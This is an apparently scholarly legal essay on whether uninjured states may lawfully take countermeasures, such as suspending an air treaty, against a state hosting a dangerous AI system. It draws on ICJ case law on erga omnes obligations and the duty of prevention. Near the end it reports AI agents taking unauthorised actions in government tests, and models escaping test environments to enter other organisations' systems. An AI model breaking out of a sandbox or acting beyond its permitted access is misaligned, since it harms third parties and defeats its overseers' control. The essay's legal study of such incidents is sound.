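# Duties Owed to All States, Article 54 and Countermeasures by Third States Against a Host of Dangerous AI

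## The question and the legal terms it depends on

When one state breaks international law and harms another, the harmed state may take countermeasures. These are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as refusing to perform a treaty, and their purpose is to make the wrongdoer stop. But states owe some duties, such as the duty not to commit genocide, to the international community as a whole. Lawyers and governments disagree about whether states that suffered no harm may take countermeasures when another state breaks such a duty. The disagreement matters for artificial intelligence because a dangerous system can do damage far from the country that hosts it, and the country it damages may have little leverage over the host.

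Suppose a company in state A runs an AI system that gets into hospital networks in state B and disables them. A's government knows and does nothing. State C is unharmed but wants the system switched off. C's air-services treaty with A lets A's airline land at C's airports, and C wants to stop honouring that treaty until A acts. A is the host state, meaning that the system runs on its territory or under its jurisdiction. B is the injured state. C is a third state if it has a legal interest in the duty A broke, and it has that interest only if A owed the duty to all other states, including C.

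Suspending an air treaty is a realistic way to put pressure on another state. In 1986 the United States suspended the landing rights of South African Airways over apartheid, contrary to a 1947 agreement between the two countries. The International Law Commission (2007), the UN body of legal experts that codifies international law and proposes its development, discusses the case in its commentary to its Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission adopted the Articles in 2001, and most of the subject's legal terms come from them.

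The Articles are not a treaty, and their authority comes largely from use. Bordin (2014), in *Reflections of Customary International Law*, observed that courts, tribunals and governments increasingly invoke the Commission's drafts as statements of custom, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as law. The extracts in *Countermeasures* include two examples. In 1997 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, relied partly on an earlier draft of the Articles when it set out the conditions for countermeasures in a dispute over dams on the Danube. In a trade case decided in 2005, the European Communities treated the finished Articles as a codification of custom on the same point. This authority helps C only where the Articles contain a rule, and they contain none on countermeasures by third states. Article 54 only preserves any right those states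 may already have to take "lawful measures".

### Wrongful acts

A state commits an internationally wrongful act when an act or omission attributable to it breaches an international obligation that binds it at the time. The law attributes to a state what its organs do, and what private persons do on its instructions or under its direction or control. If the company in A acted on its own, the attack on the hospitals is not A's act.

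A may still have to answer for its own failure to prevent the attack. The International Law Commission cites the *Corfu Channel* case, in which British ships struck mines in Albanian waters. Yugoslavia appears to have laid the mines, but the ICJ held Albania responsible because Albania knew or must have known of them and gave no warning. A similar argument against A would treat its failure to act, despite knowing of the system, as the wrongful conduct.

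Whether it matters that A was careless, or that anyone in B came to harm, depends on the particular duty. The Articles contain secondary rules, which govern when a state is responsible and what follows, but not primary rules, which set what states must do. The International Law Commission therefore rejected any general requirement of damage, since some obligations require it for a breach and others do not. For the same reason, the Articles contain no duty to restrain an AI system, so C has to find that duty in a treaty or in custom.

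A state that has committed a wrongful act must stop it if it is still going on, offer guarantees against repetition if circumstances require, and make full reparation by restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, such as an apology. Countermeasures are meant to make the state meet these obligations.

### Retorsion and countermeasures

C can put pressure on A without a legal excuse through retorsion, which means unfriendly acts that break no obligation to their target. The International Law Commission's examples include limits on diplomatic relations, embargoes of various kinds and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. C may do these things for any reason or none, as long as it has not promised A otherwise.

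A countermeasure, by contrast, does break an obligation to the target. Article 22 excuses the breach because it responds to an earlier wrongful act by the target. The same act can therefore be retorsion or a countermeasure, depending on what C owes A. If C and A have no air treaty, closing C's airports to A's airline will ordinarily be retorsion. If they have a treaty that either may end on twelve months' notice, C can give notice, wait out the year and then stop the flights without breaching the treaty. If C stops the flights tomorrow, it breaches the treaty and needs an excuse. Britain faced this choice over Yugoslavia in 1998. It was at first prepared to give the year's notice its treaty required, but then stopped the flights at once.

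The treaty stays in force throughout, and C's non-performance is excused only in relation to A. If stopping the flights also breaks an obligation that C owes to a fourth state, that state can still complain. The everyday word "sanctions" does not help classify a measure, because people use it for retorsion, countermeasures and measures ordered by the UN Security Council. If a government is reported to have imposed sanctions, it may or may not have done something that required an excuse.

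### Injured states and third states

Any state may criticise A or protest its conduct without particular legal standing. Invoking A's responsibility means taking a more formal step, such as presenting a claim or starting proceedings, and only a state that qualifies under Article 42 or Article 48 may do so.

Article 42 defines the injured state. B qualifies if A owed it the duty individually, as under a bilateral treaty. If A owed the duty to a group of states or to all states, B qualifies if the breach specially affects it. In rare cases, a breach radically changes the position of every state to which A owed the duty, as the breach of a disarmament treaty might, and all of those states then count as injured. An injured state has the full set of remedies. It can demand that A stop, claim reparation for itself and, if A refuses, take countermeasures.

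Article 48 covers states that are not injured but still have a legal interest. C qualifies in either of two cases. In the first, A owed the duty to a group of states that includes C, to protect a collective interest of the group. If the duty arises under a treaty, lawyers call it an obligation *erga omnes partes*, owed to all the parties. In the second, A owed the duty to the international community as a whole. This is an obligation *erga omnes*, owed to all, and every state qualifies without showing anything more. C need not wait for other states to join it.

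C's claims are then more limited. It can demand that A cease the wrongful act and give guarantees against repetition. It can also demand reparation, but only in the interest of B or of the people the duty protects. The International Law Commission conceded that this part of Article 48 went somewhat beyond existing law. An early case shows the difference. When Germany refused the steamship *Wimbledon* passage through the Kiel Canal, France, whose national bore the loss, sought and won damages. Japan, which had no economic interest in the voyage, joined the case and asked only for a declaration.

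The Commission described the list of claims in Article 48 as exhaustive, and the list does not include countermeasures. C's legal interest under Article 48 therefore does not by itself entitle it to suspend the treaty. But Article 48 does not rule out countermeasures by C either, because the Commission dealt with countermeasures in a separate chapter and left open there whether third states may take them.

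### The ordinary conditions

Articles 49 to 53 set the conditions for countermeasures by an injured state. It may take them only against the state responsible for the wrongful act, and only to induce that state to stop the act and make reparation, not to punish it. The measure must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. It may not involve the threat or use of force, or violate fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules against reprisals or any other peremptory norm (a rule that no agreement can set aside). The injured state must still respect the inviolability of diplomats and any dispute-settlement procedure that applies between the two states. The measure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question. Before acting, the injured state must call on the wrongdoer to comply, notify it of the decision to take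 countermeasures and offer to negotiate, although it may skip the notice and the offer for urgent steps needed to preserve its rights, such as a temporary asset freeze. It must suspend the measure if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both states, unless the wrongdoer fails to take part in good faith. It must end the measure once the wrongdoer has complied.

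Suspending landing rights meets these requirements fairly well, since flights can resume the day after A shuts the system down. Proportionality is harder to judge. In a 1978 arbitration between the United States and France, the tribunal accepted an American measure that stopped Air France's flights to Los Angeles altogether, in answer to a narrower French restriction on Pan Am. It weighed the principle at stake as well as the money, and admitted that its assessment was "very approximative". In the Danube case, by contrast, the ICJ found that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river in response to Hungary's breach of their treaty was disproportionate, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource.

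C faces a further difficulty because Article 51 measures countermeasures against "the injury suffered", and C has suffered none. The natural solution is to measure C's response against the injury to B, or to the people the duty protects. But this adapts rules that the Commission wrote for injured states, and in its commentary the Commission expressly disclaims any attempt to regulate countermeasures by other states.

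### How custom is proved

The Articles contain no rule on the point and no general treaty covers it, so C has to show that custom gives third states the right it wants to use. The Commission set out how to do this in the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The General Assembly took note of the conclusions in December 2018 and brought them to the attention of states, according to the International Law Commission's summary of the work, *Identification of customary international law*.

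A customary rule requires both a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, the acceptance of that practice as law. For a right like the one C claims, *opinio juris* means a belief that international law permits the act. Whoever asserts the rule must establish each element separately and may not infer one from the other, although a single document can be evidence of both.

Practice includes what states say as well as what they do, and sometimes deliberate inaction. It must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be universal or old. The instances must also be comparable. Cutting off voluntary aid to a government that massacres its citizens is retorsion, which is lawful, so even a hundred such cases would not show that third states may break treaties. Only acts that would otherwise have been unlawful count as the practice C needs.

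*Opinio juris* is usually harder to establish than practice. Suppose C's foreign minister announces the end of flights and says that A's conduct is intolerable. The suspension is practice, but the explanation is political and gives little evidence of what C thinks the law allows. If the minister had said that international law entitles C to suspend the treaty because A broke a duty owed to all, the statement would be good evidence of *opinio juris*. A protest from A that the suspension was illegal would be evidence against a right to suspend.

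Many governments say nothing, and under the conclusions their silence can be evidence of acceptance. This applies only if a state knew of the practice, had time to respond, and was in circumstances that called for a reaction, usually because the practice affected its own interests. Most states have no stake in flights between A and C, so their silence is weak evidence of acceptance.

If a significant number of states object to a proposed rule, it does not form. If a rule does form, a state that objected clearly and persistently while it was forming is not bound by it for as long as it keeps objecting. A could therefore try to escape even an established right of third states, provided it had objected in time.

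Court decisions and scholarly writings can help to identify a customary rule, but they do not create one. According to the United Nations commentary, the value of a judgment depends on the quality of its reasoning and on how states receive it, and scholars do not always separate the law as it is from the law they would like. The Commission's own findings deserve particular weight, including when it finds that no rule exists. In 2001 it found "no clearly recognized entitlement" of third states to take countermeasures, and left the matter to the further development of the law. C would have to show that the law has developed since then, or that the Commission misread it.

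### The four links

C's case for suspending the air treaty is a chain of four propositions:

1. A committed a breach.
2. A owed the duty it broke to all states.
3. International law allows third states to take countermeasures against such a breach.
4. C's suspension meets the conditions for countermeasures.

C needs all four. If any fails and C has no other excuse, C has broken its treaty. A would then itself be an injured state, because C owed the landing rights to A individually, and A could take countermeasures against C. Good faith would not excuse C, because a state that acts on its own assessment of another's wrongdoing does so at its own risk.

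The factual evidence for a breach covers what the system did, what A's authorities knew, and what they could have done about it. The legal evidence consists of treaty texts, court rulings on a state's duty to prevent harm beyond its borders, and arguments for applying that duty to AI. How other governments have used sanctions is not relevant to whether A committed a breach.

Whether A owed the duty to all states depends on the character of the duty. Court rulings are the best evidence of that character. Where no court has ruled, the case rests on argument from duties that courts have recognised. The 2018 conclusions expressly leave aside which obligations are owed to all states, and the International Law Commission declined to list them in 2001 because it expected the category to evolve. If C cannot show that the duty was owed to all states, it can rely instead on a treaty that binds both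 A and C and protects a collective interest, because Article 54 also reserves the position of states party to such a treaty.

The right of third states to take countermeasures is the disputed step in the argument, and it must be proved as customary law. The drafting record of Article 54 shows what governments would accept around 2000. State practice helps show whether enough states have taken such measures, and government statements help show whether those states believed the law allowed them. Court rulings are less useful here. A judgment that every state may sue over a breach is evidence that the duty is owed to all, but a state can have the power to sue without having the power to break a treaty in response.

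Whether C has met the conditions depends mostly on what C suspended, what warning it gave, how heavily the suspension falls on A and whether C can undo it. The cases on proportionality, including the air-services arbitration and the Danube judgment, are useful guides, though in both the state taking the measure was responding to a breach of its own treaty rights.

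## Court rulings on duties owed to all states

The best evidence that A owed its duty to all states would be a ruling by the International Court of Justice. The Court first ruled on such duties in the 1960s, when it refused to let two states sue for the benefit of others. Its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change comes closest to the duty C would rely on.

### South West Africa and Barcelona Traction

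After the First World War, the League of Nations put South Africa in charge of South West Africa, now Namibia, under a mandate. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, later sued South Africa over its treatment of the territory's inhabitants, though neither had suffered a loss of its own. The ICJ (1966) split evenly and rejected their claims on the President's casting vote.

The Court reasoned from how the League worked. The mandate gave individual members a few rights for their own benefit, which each could insist on. But South Africa owed its duties towards the inhabitants to the League alone, and members could insist on those duties only through the League's organs. The Court did not require material loss, but it held that a right to enforce such duties must come from some text, instrument or rule of law, and that humanitarian considerations alone cannot create one. In its view,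 the applicants were asking for an *actio popularis*, a right of any member of a community to sue in the public interest, and no such right existed in international law "as it stands at present".

The majority also objected to the consequences of the applicants' argument. Accepting it would have created "some 40 or 50 independent centres of invigilatory rights", each with its own view of what the mandate required, and South Africa would have been caught between them. That worry applies with more force to countermeasures than to lawsuits, because states that suspend treaties each act on their own view of what is required, without a court to decide the question.

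Four years later the Court took a different line, although it did not need to do so to decide the case before it. Barcelona Traction was a power company incorporated in Canada, and a Spanish court had declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium sought compensation from Spain because Belgians owned most of the shares. The ICJ (1970) rejected the claim because the measures Belgium complained of had infringed the company's rights, not its shareholders' rights. To explain why Belgium had to show a right of its own, the Court distinguished two kinds of duty. A state owes its duties about the treatment of a foreign investor to the investor's home state, and only that state can complain. It owes certain other duties to the international community as a whole. The Court called these obligations *erga omnes* and said that all states have a legal interest in seeing them performed, "in view of the importance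 of the rights involved".

The Court's examples of duties owed to all states were the bans on aggression and genocide, and the rules on basic human rights, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination. South Africa's racial policies were central to the 1966 case, so the passage looks like a retreat from that judgment. But the passage did not affect the result, and the Court did not explain what a state with a legal interest in such a duty could do about a breach.

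### The torture and genocide cases

The Court first upheld a claim on this basis in 2012. Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of torture, was living in Senegal, and Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite him. None of the alleged victims was Belgian at the time of the alleged torture. Belgium argued that it still had a special interest because it had opened its own proceedings and requested his extradition. The ICJ (2012) first considered whether being a party to the Convention against Torture was enough for Belgium to bring the claim, and held that it was.

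The Court reasoned that the parties to the Convention share an interest in preventing torture and punishing those who commit it. Whichever state a suspect is in must investigate him and submit the case for prosecution, regardless of his nationality, that of his victims or where he acted. All the other parties have a common interest in that state's compliance, so it owes the duty to each of them, and each may demand that it end a breach. The Court added that if a claimant needed a special interest, in many cases no state could bring a claim. The ruling covers only the treaty, because the Court had no jurisdiction over Belgium's claim that Senegal had also broken customary law on crimes against humanity.

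The Gambia relied on the same reasoning when it sued Myanmar in 2019 over the treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Myanmar replied that only states "adversely affected" by a breach could bring a case. It argued that even if The Gambia could invoke Myanmar's responsibility under the Genocide Convention, The Gambia would not necessarily be entitled to go to court. It also argued that the Habré ruling was limited to its facts, since Belgium had claimed a special position in that case. The ICJ (2022) rejected the objection, by fifteen votes to one according to the law firm Fietta, with Judge Xue dissenting. Jackson and Paddeu (2026), in *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations*, quote the central holding that the common interest in compliance entitles any party, "without distinction", to invoke another's responsibility. According to Mondaq's *The Gambia v Myanmar ICJ pronounces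 on key issues in international law*, the Court also thought it irrelevant whether Bangladesh, to which most of the refugees had fled, could have sued instead.

South Africa has since sued Israel under the Genocide Convention, and Canada and the Netherlands have sued Syria under the Convention against Torture. Jackson and Paddeu found only one case that rested even partly on customary duties owed to all states, Nicaragua's suit against Germany over the occupied Palestinian territory. They attribute this mostly to jurisdiction, because many treaties contain a clause sending disputes to the Court and customary law has no equivalent.

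The Court has always required jurisdiction, however important the duty at stake. In the *East Timor* case of 1995, which Mateus recounts in *Clarifying Jus Cogens, Erga Omnes and the Place of Third-party Countermeasures*, Portugal sued Australia over its dealings with Indonesia concerning the territory. The Court agreed that self-determination is a right *erga omnes* but declined to decide the case, because it would have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which was not a party and had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

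### The 2024 opinion and peremptory norms

In July 2024 the Court gave an advisory opinion on Israel's policies in the occupied Palestinian territory. It found that Israel had breached several duties owed to all states, including the duty to respect the Palestinian people's right to self-determination. It concluded that other states must therefore not recognise the situation created by Israel's unlawful presence as lawful, or help to maintain it.

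These are duties to abstain, and a state can normally meet them without breaking any promise to Israel. The Court also said that all states should see to it that obstacles to Palestinian self-determination end, but only while respecting the UN Charter and international law. A state that wanted to suspend a treaty with Israel would therefore still have needed a legal excuse from another source.

The Court held in the same opinion that self-determination under foreign occupation is also a peremptory norm. Whether a norm is peremptory depends on whether states can agree to set it aside, not on to whom the duty is owed. People often confuse peremptory norms with duties owed to all states because the two categories overlap so much. Mateus points out that every example the Court gave in 1970 of a duty owed to all states was also a standard example of a peremptory norm, and that Judge Fouad Ammoun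 discussed the same matters as peremptory norms in a separate opinion.

Jackson and Paddeu report that lawyers generally accept that every peremptory norm gives rise to duties owed to all. Using the International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms as a guide, they add to the examples from 1970 the bans on torture, crimes against humanity and apartheid, the right of self-determination, and the basic rules of humanitarian law. But not every duty owed to all comes from a peremptory norm. Senegal owed all the other parties to the Convention against Torture a preliminary inquiry into the facts about Habré, and it is hard to see that duty as one that states could not set aside by agreement.

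The Commission's list does not include the duty of prevention, which is the customary duty to use due diligence to prevent activities at home from causing significant harm abroad. So C needs some other ground for treating this duty as owed to all states.

### Three tests

The Court has used three tests to decide whether a state owes a duty to all states or to all parties to a treaty. It has never set them out together or explained how they combine.

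In 1970 and again in 2024, the International Court of Justice relied on the importance of the rights a duty protects to decide whether that duty is owed to all states. This test works well for the bans on genocide and slavery, but it gives no way to tell how important a right has to be.

In the torture and genocide cases, the International Court of Justice relied on a common interest in compliance, which it inferred from the purpose of the treaty. But almost any multilateral treaty serves some common interest. Jackson and Paddeu quote James Crawford, who led the work on the Articles on State Responsibility to its completion in 2001, asking which international obligations are not in some sense meant to protect a collective interest. It is also unclear whether every duty in such a treaty meets the test or only the central ones.

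The remaining test is whether the duty can be divided into separate duties to separate states. A duty to grant landing rights can be, because A can let C's airline land while turning away another country's. A duty not to torture one's own citizens cannot, because no state can perform it towards Belgium while breaching it towards France. If a state breaches that duty, there may be no foreign victim whose government could complain. The Court had this problem in mind in 2012 when it observed that requiring a special interest would often leave no state able to bring a claim. Of the three tests, this one best distinguishes duties owed to all states from duties that many states merely happen to share.

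### The climate opinion

The UN General Assembly asked the ICJ what international law requires of states in protecting the climate, and what follows if they fail. In its advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), the Court found, among other things, that the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment covers the climate system. A risk of significant harm triggers the duty, and the seriousness of the risk depends on how likely or foreseeable the harm is and how severe it would be. States must then exercise due diligence, and the standard varies with a state's capabilities and the available science.

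Some governments argued that a state is not responsible for the emissions of private companies. The ICJ replied that the wrongful conduct is the state's own failure to regulate the companies, so their conduct need not be attributed to the state. It also agreed with the Commission that responsibility does not require damage, and added that causation becomes relevant when someone asks for reparation.

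In paragraph 440 the Court said that certain rules about "global common goods, such as the climate system" may produce obligations *erga omnes*, meaning obligations owed to all states. It said that all states have a common interest in protecting environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas. It concluded that states owe to all others their duties to protect the climate system and other parts of the environment from greenhouse gas emissions, "in particular the obligation to prevent significant transboundary harm". It treated the duties in the UN's framework convention on climate change and the Paris Agreement as owed to all parties to those treaties.

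The Court's conclusion in paragraph 440 covers duties to protect the environment from greenhouse gases, and the Court named the duty of prevention as the main one. It did not hold that a state owes the duty of prevention to all other states for every kind of harm, wherever it falls. If a factory poisons a river that flows into a neighbouring country, that country is the obvious victim, and paragraph 440 does not clearly give every other state a legal interest. The Court had no reason to consider whether harm from an AI system is more like harm to a river or harm to the atmosphere.

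The court then held that any state may invoke responsibility for a breach of the customary duties, citing Article 48, and that any party to the climate treaties may do so for a breach of those treaties. But it limited uninjured states to the narrower claims in Article 48: an end to the breach, guarantees against repetition, and reparation on behalf of others.

The Court's statement that a non-injured state may "only" make these claims, which do not include countermeasures, is a weak argument against C. The Court was comparing the claims open to each kind of state. Its account of legal consequences covers performance, cessation and reparation, and does not discuss countermeasures even by injured states, whose right to take them is not in doubt.

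### Criticism of the reasoning

The Court applied only one of the three tests, the common interest in compliance, and left the other two out of its quotations from earlier judgments. It quoted the 1970 judgment's statement that such duties are by their nature the concern of all states, but not the next sentence, on the importance of the rights involved. It also quoted the statement in the Habré judgment that a common interest entitles each party to make a claim, and omitted the sentence that follows, about cases in which no state could claim.

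The international lawyer Priya Urs thinks the Court now requires far too little. Urs (2025), in *Open the Floodgates*, concludes that a common interest now seems to be enough, and that a wide range of multilateral duties would meet that test. She says the Court produced these obligations "like a rabbit from a magician's hat", a phrase she borrows from a judge who dissented in the Habré case.

Urs also traced the main holding to the one source the Court cited for it, a commentary by the International Law Commission. That commentary covers rules on common spaces, in particular those that are the common heritage of humankind, and relies on a 2011 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea about the high seas and the deep seabed. Neither text is about the atmosphere. When the Commission worked on the atmosphere in 2018, its members disagreed about whether the duty to protect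 it is owed to all states.

Her other main objection is to how the Court extended standing, the right to bring a claim, from treaties to custom. In the torture and genocide cases, the Court based standing on its interpretation of a particular treaty in the light of its purpose. In 2025 it recognized standing for customary duties too, apparently by analogy, although custom has no text to interpret. Urs adds that the Court turned to non-injured states without first considering whether harm to the global commons might injure every state. Judge Yusuf made a similar complaint about the Court's treatment of small island states and others hit hardest by climate change. This omission matters for countermeasures because an injured state has the ordinary right to take them and does not need Article 54.

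Jackson and Paddeu are more favourable. They welcome the result, which scholars had largely expected, and think it can be reconciled with the earlier cases. On their reading, the link to a common good establishes the common interest, and the old structural test is implicit because damage to the atmosphere often affects no single state in particular. But they call the reasoning underdeveloped and somewhat unclear. The Court said that only "certain" rules about common goods create duties owed to all states, but did not explain how to identify those rules. It also referred in one paragraph to states' obligations under the climate treaties, and in the next only to the "main mitigation obligations".

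The disagreement affects how far anyone can extend the opinion. If Urs is right, an advocate for a new duty owed to all states need only show that states share an interest in its performance, but must rely on a poorly reasoned opinion. If Jackson and Paddeu are right, the advocate must also show that the duty does not divide into separate duties to separate states. Their reading seems safer, since the Court gave no sign of abandoning its earlier cases and cited them as authority. It is also more demanding for C, because A's duty to stop the system from attacking hospitals in B looks, at first sight, like a duty that A owes to B.

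The International Law Commission may eventually supply better criteria. In 2025, on the initiative of its Japanese member, it added the identification and legal consequences of obligations *erga omnes* to its long-term programme of work, which lists candidates for study. Drafting begins only after the Commission moves a topic to its active programme and appoints a rapporteur. In April 2026, Jackson and Paddeu reported no further step.

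### Standing and countermeasures

If C overcomes all this and shows that A owed the duty to every state, it can invoke A's responsibility, and sue if some court has jurisdiction. But its legal interest in the duty may not entitle it to take countermeasures. Dawidowicz (2017), in *Third-Party Countermeasures and the ICJ*, treats a diplomatic claim, a lawsuit and a countermeasure as three ways of implementing responsibility, all of which presuppose a legal interest. He warns, however, that an entitlement to use one may not carry over to the others. If third states may take countermeasures at all, the conditions may be stricter, for example that the breach be serious.

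There is good reason for caution. When The Gambia sued Myanmar, it asked judges to decide whether Myanmar had broken the Genocide Convention, and Myanmar kept its rights in the meantime. If The Gambia had instead suspended a treaty with Myanmar, it would have withheld something it owed based on its own view of the facts. In *East Timor*, Portugal relied on a right *erga omnes*, but that did not displace the separate rule that the Court needs a state's consent to judge its conduct. Similarly, C's obligations under its air treaty with A are separate from the duty A has broken, so C needs a rule that lifts them.

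The Court came closest to ruling on such a rule in one paragraph of *Nicaragua v United States* (1986), and that paragraph goes against C. The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and had attacked Nicaraguan ports. It claimed to be defending El Salvador and other neighbours, where it said Nicaragua was sending weapons to rebels. The Court held that supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack, so the United States could not rely on self-defence. In paragraph 249 it held that Nicaragua's alleged acts, even if proved, could have justified only proportionate countermeasures by the states that were their victims. They could not justify countermeasures by a third state, the United States, and in particular intervention involving the use of force.

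Lawyers disagree about how broadly this paragraph applies. Read literally, it rules out third-state countermeasures in general and mentions force only as the worst case. The phrase "in particular" would make little sense if the Court had meant to exclude only forcible measures.

Those who read the Nicaragua judgment narrowly point out that the American conduct under discussion was largely forcible, and that even a victim state may not use force as a countermeasure. The United States had withdrawn from the proceedings and had never claimed a right to take countermeasures for other states, so the judges heard no argument for such a right. The Court also used "third State" to mean a state that was not the victim. It did not ask whether Nicaragua owed the duty in question to all states, or whether the United States had a legal interest in it.

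The narrow reading of *Nicaragua* is better for breaches of duties owed to all states, mainly because the Court never addressed them. Even so, the paragraph does not support C. Where a breach wrongs only particular states, *Nicaragua* is strong authority that other states may not take countermeasures on their behalf. If A owed its duty to B alone, C would be in much the same position as the United States in that case.

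### How much the rulings prove

A judgment binds only the parties to the case, and an advisory opinion binds nobody, so both matter to C only as evidence of the law. The torture and genocide rulings are strong evidence because the Court explained its reasoning, applied it in both cases, and had the agreement of nearly all the judges in the second. The 2025 holding on the duty of prevention also has the Court's authority, but the Court gave much less argument for it, and governments have had little time to react.

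The rulings are also better evidence for the duties they name than for similar duties. Nobody now needs to argue that the duty not to commit genocide is owed to all states. But anyone proposing a new duty can rely only on the Court's tests, which it has not applied consistently.

Court rulings on countermeasures by third states are likely to remain rare, because a state would have to break a treaty, be sued for it, and claim the right to take such countermeasures as its defence. States that could have used this defence have relied on other arguments.

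The Court could still settle the matter quickly. Jackson and Paddeu describe how it has repeatedly accepted the Commission's proposals as custom with little or no discussion of state practice. It did so in 1997 with the defence of necessity, seven years after an arbitral tribunal had found that the defence was not part of customary law, and in 2007 with the rule against assisting another state's wrongful act. In the climate opinion it did so with a non-injured state's right to claim reparation for others, which the Commission itself had described as going beyond existing law. In each case the Commission had written a rule for the Court to adopt, but Article 54 does not contain one.

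## Legal arguments that hosting a dangerous AI system breaches a duty owed to all

No court has decided whether a state breaks international law by letting a dangerous AI system run on its territory. C would have to argue from rules that courts developed for sea mines, river pollution and greenhouse gases. Recent writing on AI and international law deals mostly with whether a state must act at all, so C would have to develop for itself much of the argument that A owed the duty to every state.

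### The company's conduct and the state's

C cannot simply treat the attack on B's hospitals as an attack by A. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, notes in a paper on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that international law does not bind companies directly. A licence to operate or a tax break for a data centre would not normally amount to the instructions, direction or control that would make a private laboratory's conduct A's own.

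The position changes if a government body runs the system. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government organisation, disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised actions during its security tests, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches* (2026). If such a body's agent broke into a foreign hospital's network, the hospital's government could argue that the intrusion was the host state's own act. A state may also be responsible before it uses a system. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* discusses a state that fails to make sure a military system complies with international law while developing or buying it.

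Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, so claims against a host state will usually concern what it failed to do. The ICJ took this approach to private emissions in its climate opinion. A piece in Just Security, a law and policy forum, applies the idea to AI agents and argues that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow the development and use of agents on their territory. On this view, the duty covers harm to companies and individuals abroad as well as to states, and it applies whether an agent malfunctions or somebody misuses it.

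### The source of the duty

The oldest version of the duty is broad, with little detail about what a state must do. In *Corfu Channel* the ICJ held that a state may not knowingly allow "its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States". The duty of prevention is more detailed, requiring a state to assess risks, warn its neighbours and control hazardous activities, but the ICJ developed it in environmental disputes.

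Courts have often treated the two as one. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, Oyarzábal (2026) proposed a way to separate them to his colleagues on the International Law Commission. The broad rule against allowing harmful activities would be the foundation. The duty of prevention would be its environmental form, with a threshold of significant harm and a requirement of impact assessment. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state has complied. He also warned against treating environmental law as a template for other fields, since some of its features may not suit them. The International Law Association, a scholarly body, abandoned its own study of due diligence because it could not find a method that worked across fields.

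Governments disagree about due diligence in cybersecurity, the field closest to AI. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts by computer, but called this a voluntary norm. Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland and France are among the states that have since described due diligence in cyberspace as a binding obligation. The UN disarmament research institute's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (UNIDIR, 2026) reports that states still differ on the duty's legal status, what conduct it requires, what a state must know for it to apply and how much harm triggers it.

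The Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025. Its rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, said in a speech published by the Council of Europe that it is often unclear what due diligence requires and when it applies. So C has good authority for arguing that A may not knowingly shelter an attack on foreign hospitals, but much less for arguing that A had to test the system and warn B before anything happened.

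### What A knew and could do

In *Corfu Channel* the Court refused to assume that a state knows of harmful acts just because they begin on its territory. In 2021 the UN experts took the view that a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of the activity or has received notice of it in good faith, and that it need not monitor everything on its networks. B can therefore remove most doubt about A's knowledge by writing to A, though in the hospital case A already knows.

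It is less clear whether a state is responsible when it did not know but should have. Oyarzábal asked the Commission to look more closely at the "ought to have known" standard, and observed that the more technical capability a state has, the more it should know. A government with its own AI testing institute would find it harder to plead ignorance than one without.

Two disclosures from July 2026 describe the closest real cases. OpenAI reported that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered another company's systems. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which its models reached the internet during security tests and entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest occurred in April, but Anthropic learned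 of all three only through its July review. The two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed nothing.

The incidents would make a poor case against a host state under the knowledge requirement, because a government could hardly have known in April what the company discovered in July. They are also not evidence of harm across a border, because Anthropic's account does not say where the three organisations are. The incidents matter mainly for later cases, because the companies' published accounts gave any government that hosts such testing reason to foresee that an agent might leave its test environment. Such a government would find it harder to argue that a similar incident abroad was unforeseeable.

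A must also have had what UNIDIR describes as a real possibility of preventing or reducing the harm through reasonable action. A can order a company to shut down a system running in a data centre in A. It can also act through the firms that supply computing power, which can identify customers, keep records and cut off access. Luo (2026) proposes that states could discharge their duty by regulating these firms according to the severity and likelihood of harm, what is known about the risk, and how much control they have. But if copies of the system are running in other countries, or the company has published the model for anyone to download, a shutdown order in A may achieve little.

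One state may then regulate the company, another the data centre, and a third the customer. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that cross-border harm is inherent in AI supply chains for reasons like this. The climate opinion offers some help, since the ICJ accepted that a risk can arise from the combined acts of many states and private actors. By analogy, A could not excuse its inaction by pointing to the other hosts, although each host would have to do only what was within its power.

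### How much care the duty requires

A state can meet its duty of prevention even if its neighbours are harmed. The Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm, a separate text from the Articles on State Responsibility, require states to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm or minimise the risk. If A had licensed the system, inspected the company and ordered a shutdown when the attack began, it might well have met its duty even though the hospitals lost their networks.

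The environmental cases give some idea of what counts as appropriate. Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, traces the test through the ICJ's decisions. In a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on their border river, the Court said a state must adopt suitable rules and enforce them with some vigilance against public and private operators. In the climate opinion, it added that a state must do more as the possible harm becomes more likely and more serious. International standards, some of which may not be binding, also affect what a state must do. The test varies with a state's capabilities, so a rich country that hosts several leading laboratories would face a stricter one than a poor country with a single rented data centre.

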